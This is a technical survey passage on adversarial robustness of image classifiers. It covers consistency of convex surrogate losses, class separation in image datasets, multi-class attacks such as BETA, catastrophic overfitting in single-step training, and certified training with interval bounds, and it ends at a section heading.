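If the means are equal and the variances differ, uniqueness can hold for every ε. Frank proves this when the narrower class also has the higher peak, which is always the case if the labels are equally common. Suppose they are, both means are 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for label +1 and 2 for label −1. The best robust classifier predicts +1 on an interval around zero and −1 outside it. The interval ends at ±1.36 without an adversary, ±2.35 at ε = 0.5 and ±3.57 at ε = 1. Far enough from zero, −1 inputs are so much more common than +1 inputs that predicting −1 there lowers the robust error however large ε is. This classifier therefore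 always has a lower robust error than a constant classifier, which has 50%, but its robust error is already 45.5% at ε = 0.5 and 49.4% at ε = 1.

### Distributions where uniqueness fails

Uniqueness can also fail at a single value of ε. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and label +1 is twice as common as label −1. From left to right, the density of the +1 inputs falls linearly and that of the −1 inputs rises linearly. The best threshold has a robust error of (2/9)(1 + ε)², and always predicting +1 has a robust error of 1/3. The two are equal only at ε ≈ 0.225, so this is the only radius at which a convex loss is inconsistent. Frank notes that when one label is more common than the other, uniqueness often fails at only a few values of ε.

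A more worrying example fails at every positive ε. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and η is 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. Without an adversary, the best classifier is unique and has its threshold at zero. With ε = 0.1, any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has the same robust error, 32.5%:

- The adversary can move every input within 0.1 of the threshold to either side, so these inputs, 10% of the total, are always misclassified.
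- A quarter of the remaining 90% have the less likely label and are misclassified too.

Moving the threshold within this range changes which inputs are always misclassified, but not how many. But a classifier that predicts +1 between −0.1 and 0, −1 between 0 and 0.1, and agrees with all the thresholds elsewhere has three boundaries instead of one. The adversary can make it misclassify every input between −0.2 and 0.2, and the robust error is 40%. Classifiers that make these predictions with scores of ±1/n between −0.1 and 0.1 approach the lowest adversarial logistic loss, about 0.62, as n grows.

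The original data satisfy Massart's noise condition, since η is always 1/4 away from 1/2. The attack breaks this condition by moving −1 inputs from the left and +1 inputs from the right into the middle, where 15% of the attacked examples then have η\* = 1/2. So fairly clear labels in the original data do not guarantee that convex losses are consistent. If the two halves of the data are at least 2ε apart, this attack is impossible, and convex losses are consistent again.

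Frank calls the distributions on which consistency fails "rather atypical", but the examples only partly support this. Failure at one exact radius hardly matters, but for the equal-variance Gaussians consistency fails at every large ε, and the last example is not especially strange. All the examples are one-dimensional. Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions have the uniqueness property, and no general method is known for checking it in higher dimensions.

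### Bounds for a given distribution

Consistency does not determine how close to its minimum the surrogate risk must be. Frank's 2025 paper gives bounds. Suppose that under some attack that is optimal for the surrogate, η\* is always at least a away from 1/2, and that C\*(1/2 − a) < φ(0). Then

excess robust error ≤ 2.618 / (φ(0) − C\*(1/2 − a)) × excess surrogate risk

The denominator is the smallest possible increase in loss from giving an attacked input a score of zero. For the logistic loss with a = 1/4, it is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, so the factor is 20.0.

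| a | Likelier label has probability at least | Factor, logistic | Factor, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 130 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 51% | about 13,000 | 131 |

If training ends with the surrogate loss 0.01 above its minimum and a = 1/4, the robust error is at most 20 percentage points above its minimum for the logistic loss and 5.2 points for the hinge loss. For small a, the factor grows like 1/a² for the logistic loss but like 1/a for the hinge loss, because the conditional logistic risk is almost flat near η = 1/2.

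The constant 2.618, or (3 + √5)/2, comes from a trade-off in the proof. Suppose a classifier labels an example correctly under the fixed attack but incorrectly under an attack tailored to the classifier. If the score under the fixed attack is large, the tailored attack must have raised the surrogate loss considerably. If the score is small, the conditional risk is already well above the minimum. Either way the mistake adds to the excess surrogate risk, and Frank chooses the cut-off between large and small scores so that both cases give the same factor. The constant is probably not the best possible. For the ρ-margin loss, where the formula applies with a = 0, it gives a factor of 5.2, although the true bound has a factor of 1.

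The condition on η\* is hard to verify because it concerns the attacked data. Frank confirms it for an example with η equal to 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on another, separated by a gap of at least 2ε. There the optimal attack leaves the data unchanged, and a = 1/4. It is an open question which other properties of the original data would guarantee the condition.

A more general bound needs only uniqueness up to degeneracy. Let H(z) be the share of attacked examples for which η\* is within z of 1/2, replaced by the smallest concave function that is never below it. Let ψ be the function from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues that relates excess error to excess surrogate risk, and choose θ so that ψ(θ) is one sixth of the excess adversarial surrogate risk. If that excess is small enough,

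excess robust error ≤ 6θ + 6·√(2e·H(θ)·log(1/(2H(θ))))

When no attacked examples have η\* = 1/2, H(θ) tends to zero with θ, and so does the bound. The more examples have η\* close to 1/2, the faster H rises from zero and the weaker the bound becomes. For two equally common Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means at most √2 apart, Frank shows that H(z) is at most 16z/(distance between the means − 2ε). This estimate grows without limit as ε approaches half the distance between the means.

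The general bound proves convergence but is far too weak to apply to a training run. With means of −0.7 and 0.7 and ε = 0.5, the lowest robust error is 42.1% and H(z) is at most 40z. The bound then guarantees a robust error within ten percentage points of the minimum only if the excess surrogate risk is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the logistic loss, or 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the hinge loss.

Some of this weakness comes from the proof, and Frank says that the factors of 6 appear to be an artefact. But even the best possible bound would require a very small excess loss. The score 0.4x minimises the adversarial logistic loss on these data. If we change it within 0.26 of zero so that it alternates rapidly between 1/n and −1/n, the robust error rises by about ten points, to 52%, while the excess logistic loss tends to only about 0.00009 as n grows. An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore cannot guarantee a robust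 error within ten points of its minimum on this distribution, even though the logistic loss is consistent there.

### Choosing the decision threshold

All these failures use scores that change sign very close to zero. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, show that a different decision threshold avoids them. Instead of predicting +1 when the score is at least 0, the classifier predicts +1 when the score is at least t, and we choose t after training to make the robust error as low as possible. For the logistic loss, they prove that

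robust error at the best t − lowest robust error ≤ 1.22·√(excess adversarial surrogate risk)

This holds on every distribution they consider, with no condition on uniqueness. They assume the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and perturbed inputs stay inside it. If training ends with the loss 0.01 above its minimum, the robust error at the best threshold is at most 12.2 percentage points above its own minimum.

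The proof rewrites the adversarial surrogate risk as an integral over all thresholds t. The integrand at t is a weighted robust error of the classifier with that threshold, where mistakes on +1 examples have weight −φ′(t) and mistakes on −1 examples have weight −φ′(−t). If the surrogate risk is close to its minimum, this weighted error must be close to its minimum at most thresholds. The two weights are almost equal near t = 0, so some threshold near zero must give a robust error close to the minimum. But a single threshold contributes nothing to the integral, so the robust error at exactly t = 0 may still be high.

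The result therefore does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which fixes the threshold at zero. On the ball, fₙ has a score of 1/n everywhere except at the centre. With any threshold above 1/n, it always predicts −1, and its robust error falls from 100% to 50%. In the Gaussian example with rapidly alternating scores, a threshold slightly above 1/n lowers the robust error from 52% to 42.3%, which is 0.2 percentage points above the minimum. Li and Telgarsky acknowledge that their bound is false at threshold zero and give a counterexample with two inputs.

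They conclude that convex losses are appropriate for adversarial training, whereas Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues had recommended non-convex ones. This seems right for two classes, as long as someone adjusts the threshold. Doing so requires estimating the robust error at several thresholds on data not used for training, and those estimates depend on the quality of the attack. But the threshold is a single number, and adjusting it does not require retraining the network.

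### Shallow networks trained against an exact adversary

The results so far assume that training gets close to the lowest surrogate risk. Li and Telgarsky also prove that gradient descent can achieve this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The labels may be noisy, and the adversary may use ℓ∞ or other common kinds of perturbation whose size stays fixed as the network grows. Their procedure is as follows:

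1. Start with random Gaussian weights in the hidden layer. The output weights are random signs, which training leaves unchanged.
2. At each step, find the exact worst perturbation of every training example, and take a gradient step on the logistic loss at those inputs.
3. Stop when the weights have moved a set distance from their starting values, or after a fixed number of steps.
4. Keep the weights that had the lowest adversarial training loss.

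With n training examples, √n hidden units, n steps and suitable scaling, the adversarial logistic risk on new data tends, as n grows, to the lowest value any classifier can attain. By the threshold result, the robust error at the best threshold then also tends to its minimum.

Stopping early keeps the weights close to their starting values. There the network is almost linear in its weights, with fixed features, so the surrogate risk is almost convex and gradient descent can reach a risk about as low as that of any other weights nearby. A wide network has good weights nearby because small changes to many units can together approximate any continuous function. The short distance also limits overfitting. Early stopping helps in practice too. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose robust test error rose from a best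 of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. But Li and Telgarsky warn that their proof probably requires stopping long before this overfitting begins.

The theorem describes the limit, and the network and training set that guarantee getting close to it can be very large. Both sizes depend on R, a measure of how complex an infinitely wide network must be to come close to the lowest risk, and the width grows with the eighth power of R. If R is 1, a width of order 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms, is enough to come within about 0.1 of the lowest adversarial logistic risk. For perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1, the guarantee also requires about a billion training examples. An excess risk of 0.1 would still allow a robust error 39 percentage points above the minimum. These sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller networks may do just as well.

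A more basic limitation is that the guarantee requires training with an exact adversary, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the worst perturbation for such a network. Li and Telgarsky leave open whether training with PGD would give a similar guarantee, even if the network only had to be robust to PGD attacks.

### Distances between classes of images

No one can compute η\* for photographs, but a simpler condition guarantees realizability, namely that the classes lie more than 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in four image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances.

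| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is greater than 2ε, and MNIST's would be even at the ε of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, and Yang and colleagues found a few similar cases in Restricted ImageNet. A duplicate with two labels makes a dataset unrealizable at any ε. But if a share p of the examples conflict in this way and lie more than 2ε from all the others, a classifier can give them a score of zero and fit the rest, so the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is at most p·φ(0). Minimising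 the surrogate then gives a robust error of at most p.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a smooth score is enough to classify separated data robustly. If the classes are at least 2r apart, let

f(x) = (distance from x to the −1 class − distance from x to the +1 class) / 2r

Every +1 input has a score of at least 1, and every −1 input has a score of at most −1. Moving an input by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the score changes by at most ε/r. The worst margin is therefore at least 1 − ε/r. For one CIFAR-10 class against the other nine, with r = 0.106 and ε = 0.031, this bound is 0.71. Multiplying the score by 10 raises the bound to 7.1, so the adversarial logistic loss on the training images is at most 0.0009.

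This shows that the training set is realizable, but the distribution behind it may not be. The smallest distance between classes in a sample is never less than the smallest distance in the distribution, and it tends to fall as the sample grows. *How to Compare Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers from a Global Perspective* (2020) reports minimum distances of 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for MNIST, using 10,000 images from each. Yang and colleagues found 0.212 and 0.737 on the full training sets. *How to Compare* also reports a distance of only 0.07 for traffic signs, barely above 0.062, the usual 2ε for CIFAR-10.

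A sample in many dimensions can look separated even if the classes are identical. Suppose every image has 3,072 independent random pixel values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and we assign the labels by tossing a coin. No classifier can do better than chance. Yet the probability that two given images are within 0.212 of each other in the ℓ∞ norm is about 10⁻¹²⁹⁴, so any training set we could collect would look well separated. Real images are far more regular, but the example shows that separation in a sample is weak evidence by itself that the classes are separated. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) makes the related criticism that the ℓ∞ distance between two images depends only on the pixel that differs most, so it is nearly always close to 1 and hardly distinguishes one pair of images from another.

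Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish that the distribution is separated. They argue that images of different classes that lie close together must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lay within 2ε of a differently labelled training image, so probably fewer than 0.03% of new images lie that close to one in that particular training set. But a new image could still lie close to possible images of another class that are not in the training set. The better reason to think that these classes are separated is that people can label almost all of the images correctly, and changes of size ε rarely confuse them.

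If CIFAR-10 is realizable at the usual ε, convex losses are consistent on it and the lowest adversarial cross-entropy is zero. Trained networks remain far above that minimum. The network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had an adversarial cross-entropy of at least 0.38 on test images. Class separation is also a poor guide to choosing the training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training radius less than a fifth of the one the measured separation would suggest.

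## How real training departs from the theory: many classes and inexact attacks

Most of the theorems so far assume two classes and an adversary that always finds the worst perturbation. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and PGD can miss the worst perturbation. With more than two classes, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not cause a mistake even when another one would. The adversarial cross-entropy is still an upper bound on the robust error, but this is guaranteed only if the search is exact.

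### Cross-entropy with three classes

With two classes, the input with the highest loss is also a worst input for the error. With three, it may not be. Suppose the adversary can move an input to only two places, where the network gives these probabilities:

| | True class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.916 | Correct |
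| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.799 | Wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy chooses the perturbation that gives the true class the lowest probability. The network may still classify that input correctly if the remaining probability is spread over several classes. Another perturbation may cause a mistake even though it leaves the true class with a higher probability, because it gives a single wrong class more.

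With K classes, a cross-entropy loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction. A loss above log K guarantees a mistake, because the true class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one. Between these two values, the prediction can be right or wrong. This range is empty for two classes, but runs from 0.693 to 2.303 for ten classes and from 0.693 to 6.908 for a thousand.

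Robey and colleagues give an example with a linear classifier and an exact search. At the point (x₁, x₂), the scores of the three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), its true class is the first, and the adversary can move it by up to 0.8 in the Euclidean norm.

| What the adversary maximises | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | Correct |
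| A wrong class's lead over the true class | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.920 | Wrong |

### Different objectives for the attacker and the defender

Robey and colleagues blame the direction of an inequality. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the 0/1 loss. A defender who pushes an upper bound low enough forces the error down with it. But an attacker who pushes an upper bound up has not necessarily raised the error at all, as the examples show. They therefore give the attacker a different objective, the largest lead that any wrong class has over the true one:

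maximum, over wrong classes j and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, of scoreⱼ(x′) − score of the true class at x′

The attacker can use gradient steps to maximise the difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score, so the attack needs no surrogate. If the largest difference over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes a mistake, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation found. Because the attacker and defender no longer optimise the same quantity, Robey and colleagues call this a non-zero-sum game.

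They also claim that ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. This goes too far, because the upper bound on the robust error holds for any number of classes, even when the highest loss occurs at an input that the network classifies correctly. The new objective gives a tighter bound, because the loss at their perturbation is at least log 2 whenever a mistake is possible and never exceeds the highest cross-entropy. In the linear example, the new objective gives 0.920 instead of 0.970.

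With two classes, both objectives lead to the same perturbation, so the non-zero-sum game is ordinary adversarial training on the logistic loss. The counterexample on the ball therefore applies to it too. Robey and colleagues leave consistency to future work.

Their attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". It works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, start from a random perturbation and take a fixed number of steps that raise that class's lead over the true class. After each step, move back inside the allowed region if necessary.
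2. Keep the perturbation with the largest lead.
3. In training, take a gradient step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

BETA training requires nine searches per example on CIFAR-10, and would require 999 with a thousand classes. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that it takes significantly more computation than PGD training.

When used to attack nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps gave a robust accuracy within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and was about five times as fast on average. But AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD, also with 30 steps, did at least as well as BETA on all nine. So the experiment supports attacking one wrong class at a time, but it doesn't show that BETA is better than existing attacks of that kind.

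The training results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. No single attack was the strongest on every network, so each robust accuracy is the lowest that any of the five attacks found. The "best" checkpoint is the one that did best on held-out data during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
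| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA is only 0.7 points ahead of PGD, and the results table gives no spread over repeated runs. The gap is larger at the end of training, because BETA avoids most of the late decline in robustness seen in long PGD runs. Robey and colleagues attribute that decline to the attacker's use of the wrong surrogate. If so, BETA should not have this advantage with two classes, where the objectives coincide, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10, which has ten. BETA also does several times as much searching as PGD, which may explain part of the difference.

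Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, restates the argument and calls BETA's robustness on CIFAR-10 competitive. No one seems to have published an independent test or rebuttal of BETA training.

### Consistency with more than two classes

Some of the two-class theory carries over to more classes. We can add any number of classes that never occur to the example of two identical classes on the ball. If a classifier gives these extra classes very low scores, its cross-entropy nearly equals the logistic loss on the difference between the other two scores. The sequence fₙ therefore still approaches the minimum loss, 0.693, with a robust error of 100%, so cross-entropy is not adversarially consistent, however many classes there are.

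The two-class result for realizable data also holds with K classes. If a classifier has zero robust error, we can give its predicted class a score of c and every other class a score of zero. The adversarial cross-entropy is then log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−c)), which tends to zero as c grows. The rest of the proof is the same as for two classes.

Much less is known about other distributions. Frank's 2025 bounds cover only two classes. With more than two classes, no one seems to have characterised which losses are adversarially consistent, or on which distributions cross-entropy is consistent.

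*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves a different kind of guarantee for many classes, called an H-consistency bound. It has the form

excess robust error + gap for the error ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk + gap for the surrogate)

Both excesses are relative to the best classifier in H, and Γ is an increasing function. Each minimisability gap is the difference between the lowest risk in H and the average of the pointwise minima. The results cover several families of losses, including "max losses", which depend on the difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and smooth adversarial versions of a family that includes cross-entropy.

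If the surrogate's gap is above zero, the right-hand side of the bound does not shrink to zero as training approaches the minimum. On the two-feature data used earlier for linear models, the adversarial ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.2 has a lowest average of 0.1, although the loss on any single input can be zero. The surrogate's gap is therefore 0.1, while the gap for the error is zero. Γ can be the identity here because this loss is never below the 0/1 loss. The bound then allows a robust error of up to 10% at the minimum, which is exactly the minimiser's robust error.

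### When the attack misses the worst input

PGD gives only a lower bound on the highest loss within ε, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low robust error.

Suppose an input at 0 has label +1 and ε = 1. The classifier's score is 3 at the input, falls to −5 at −0.5, and rises to 5 at −1. The score initially falls to the left, so an attack that takes one full-length step lands at −1, where the logistic loss is 0.007. If every example were like this, dividing the training loss by log 2 would give an estimated robust error of about 1%, but the true robust error would be 100% because the classifier gets the point at −0.5 wrong.

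Multi-step attacks usually come much closer to the worst case. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, the best PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 46.7% under ten-step PGD and 43.6% under BETA. A network they trained with a single-step attack ended with 94.2% accuracy under that attack but 0.0% under the improved PGD from AutoAttack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

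x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss at x)

FGSM is attractive because it is fast. An epoch of FGSM training takes about as long as two ordinary epochs, whereas PGD with N steps makes training roughly N times slower. FGSM also finds the exact worst perturbation if the loss is linear throughout the allowed region.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) identified and named catastrophic overfitting, a failure in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD but remains robust to FGSM. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good approximation to PGD, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the average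 FGSM loss.

They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. It is 1 when the loss is linear and about zero when the two gradients are unrelated, and it dropped sharply at the collapse. The failure can occur even in small networks, because a single convolutional filter can make a network non-linear enough for FGSM to fail.

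A network can lower its FGSM loss by lowering the highest loss within ε, or by bending the loss surface so that the single step lands where the loss is low. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of this bending when they attacked a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, with FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255. As in the example with scores of 3, −5 and 5, the mistakes lay between the original image and the images used in training.

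*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these examples appear before the network collapses, as a small early sign.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured how little the training loss changes during the collapse. He saved the weights every 100 batches, and a running average of them that stayed robust throughout. He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, while 69–77% of the robustness to PGD disappeared. Minimising this loss therefore does almost nothing to favour the robust network. Clean accuracy rose from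 73% to 80% during the collapse, so someone monitoring only clean accuracy and the training loss would not have noticed the problem.

### Remedies for single-step training

Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point within ε, which raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 made it collapse again. They described the method as as effective as PGD training. That holds against the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues published, but PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, taking 69 minutes instead of the 12 needed for FGSM.

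Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was still zero at 10/255. They rejected the explanation that random starts help by making the training examples more varied, because robustness did not fall when they forced PGD to use only the corners of the allowed region, as FGSM does. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 was almost as good as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%, stopping both early). The random start probably helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Their method, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment and prevented the collapse at larger ε too.

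Many other methods have followed. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), by Pan and Yao, compares more than twenty of them on the same architectures and training schedules, without extra data. The table gives some of its AutoAttack accuracies at ε = 8/255, as Pan reports them, along with the accuracy of Pan's own method.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
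| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| NuAT (penalises differences between clean and attacked scores) | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, which usually comes from before the collapse. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on validation images falls more than eight points below its best. On CIFAR-10, it matches PGD with averaged weights using about half the computation. But only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs needed a reset, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100, no run needed a reset, so the result there comes from the underlying training method.

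*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a remedy that needs less compute and adapts the norm used in the attack. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, it reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark. The attack itself adds only 2% to the compute needed for FGSM training.

The remaining problem is that these remedies do not always transfer to other datasets. NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues tested several remedies on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise, had an AutoAttack accuracy of only 1.90%, and a method that penalises abnormal examples had 1.89%. Their search found no settings for the older methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.54% on PathMNIST. It compares the gradient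 at the start of the attack with the gradient at the perturbed input, which training computes anyway, and shortens the step when the two disagree. Each of these remedies either makes the attack a better approximation or steers training away from places where the approximation is poor, but none restores the upper bound.

### Certified training

Certified training makes the opposite error. It calculates a range that must contain every score the network can produce when the input is perturbed by at most ε, instead of searching for a bad perturbation. The resulting loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, and it is usually higher because the range is too wide.

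The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with an interval for each pixel, with centre μ and radius r = ε, and pushes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b gives

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, if two inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.3 and radius 0.1, and the weights are 2 and −1, the output has centre 0.7 and radius 0.3, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0. For an increasing function such as the ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. At the last layer, training takes the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for every other class, and minimises the cross-entropy of that combination. This gives

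robust error × log 2 ≤ highest cross-entropy within ε ≤ cross-entropy from the bounds

with all three averaged over the examples.

IBP is loose because it ignores dependencies between units. If a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the output is always zero. But IBP bounds the two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so IBP's bounds on the difference are −1 and 1.

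Tighter methods track these dependencies. If the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, they enclose the ReLU's graph between straight lines instead of in a box. The box, the region between the lines, and the triangle that is the smallest convex shape containing the graph are all called convex relaxations. A convex relaxation is used to bound the network's outputs, whereas a convex surrogate is a loss that is convex in the margin. The two choices are independent, so one could combine interval bounds with the non-convex ρ-margin loss. Using a convex relaxation also does not make training a convex problem in the weights.

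### Why tighter bounds can train worse

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations and found that a tighter one is not necessarily better for training, even though it certifies more images on a given network. They measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. They then trained new networks with each relaxation, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

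| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | No |

The loosest relaxation gave the best results on both datasets. Jovanović and colleagues explain this by the two properties in the last columns.

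Some relaxations make the training loss jump as the weights change. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), with input x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w, always outputs zero. When x + w can have either sign, hBox uses the same loose box as IBP for each ReLU, and the lower bound on the difference is −1 − w. Once w reaches 1, x + w can no longer be negative, so hBox treats both ReLUs exactly and the bound jumps from nearly −2 to 0. The gradient just below w = 1 does not reflect this improvement.

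Sensitivity measures how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. When Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights along a fixed direction, the IBP bounds were piecewise linear in the size of the shift. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds were ratios of polynomials whose degree can multiply with every layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, their formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

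Jovanović and colleagues tested the first property directly by loosening IBP in two ways, one continuous and one that added many jumps. With one setting, the continuous version certified 80.0% of the MNIST images, while the version with the most jumps certified 57.0%, even though its bounds were strictly tighter. The evidence for sensitivity is weaker because it rests mainly on comparisons between relaxations that also differ in other ways.

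They also prove that the best certified accuracy any weights can reach is at least as high with a strictly tighter relaxation as with a looser one. They conclude that only tightness would matter with a perfect optimiser. But training minimises a cross-entropy, and the weights that minimise it need not minimise the share of uncertified images. Part of the paradox could therefore come from the surrogate loss rather than from the difficulty of minimising it.

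### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is still the standard tool, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that it is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. *CTBENCH* (2024), a common test bed for the field, found that networks trained by different certified methods tend to make the same mistakes. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and notes that until very recently these bounds worked for only a few kinds of network, mostly those with ReLU units.

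Certified accuracy also remains well below the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. The IBP network of Jovanović and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 29.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, while the best methods in Pan's comparison reached about 50% under AutoAttack at the same radius. The comparison is rough, because the IBP network was small and newer methods improve on plain IBP. Some of the gap may come from predictions that are robust but hard to certify.

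Recent methods try to narrow the gap by combining the two approaches. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that current schemes mix adversarial training with bounds from relaxations. After training, they certify the network with branch-and-bound, a slower and more precise method that splits the problem into smaller cases. The attack's loss is at most the highest loss within ε, and the loss from the bounds is at least that high, so a mixture of the two can be above or below the highest loss. These schemes therefore do not always minimise an upper bound on the robust error, and the guarantee comes from certifying the trained network.

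## Deep networks trained on adversarial cross-entropy

No theorem covers deep networks trained with PGD, but experiments show that this training greatly lowers their measured robust error. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at ε = 8/255, and it classified 45.8% of test images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

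The RobustBench leaderboard lists their network at 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training therefore cut the measured robust error from 100% to about 56%. The network did better against an attacker without access to it, correctly classifying 64.2% of the images when Mądry and colleagues computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy.

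### Gains since 2017

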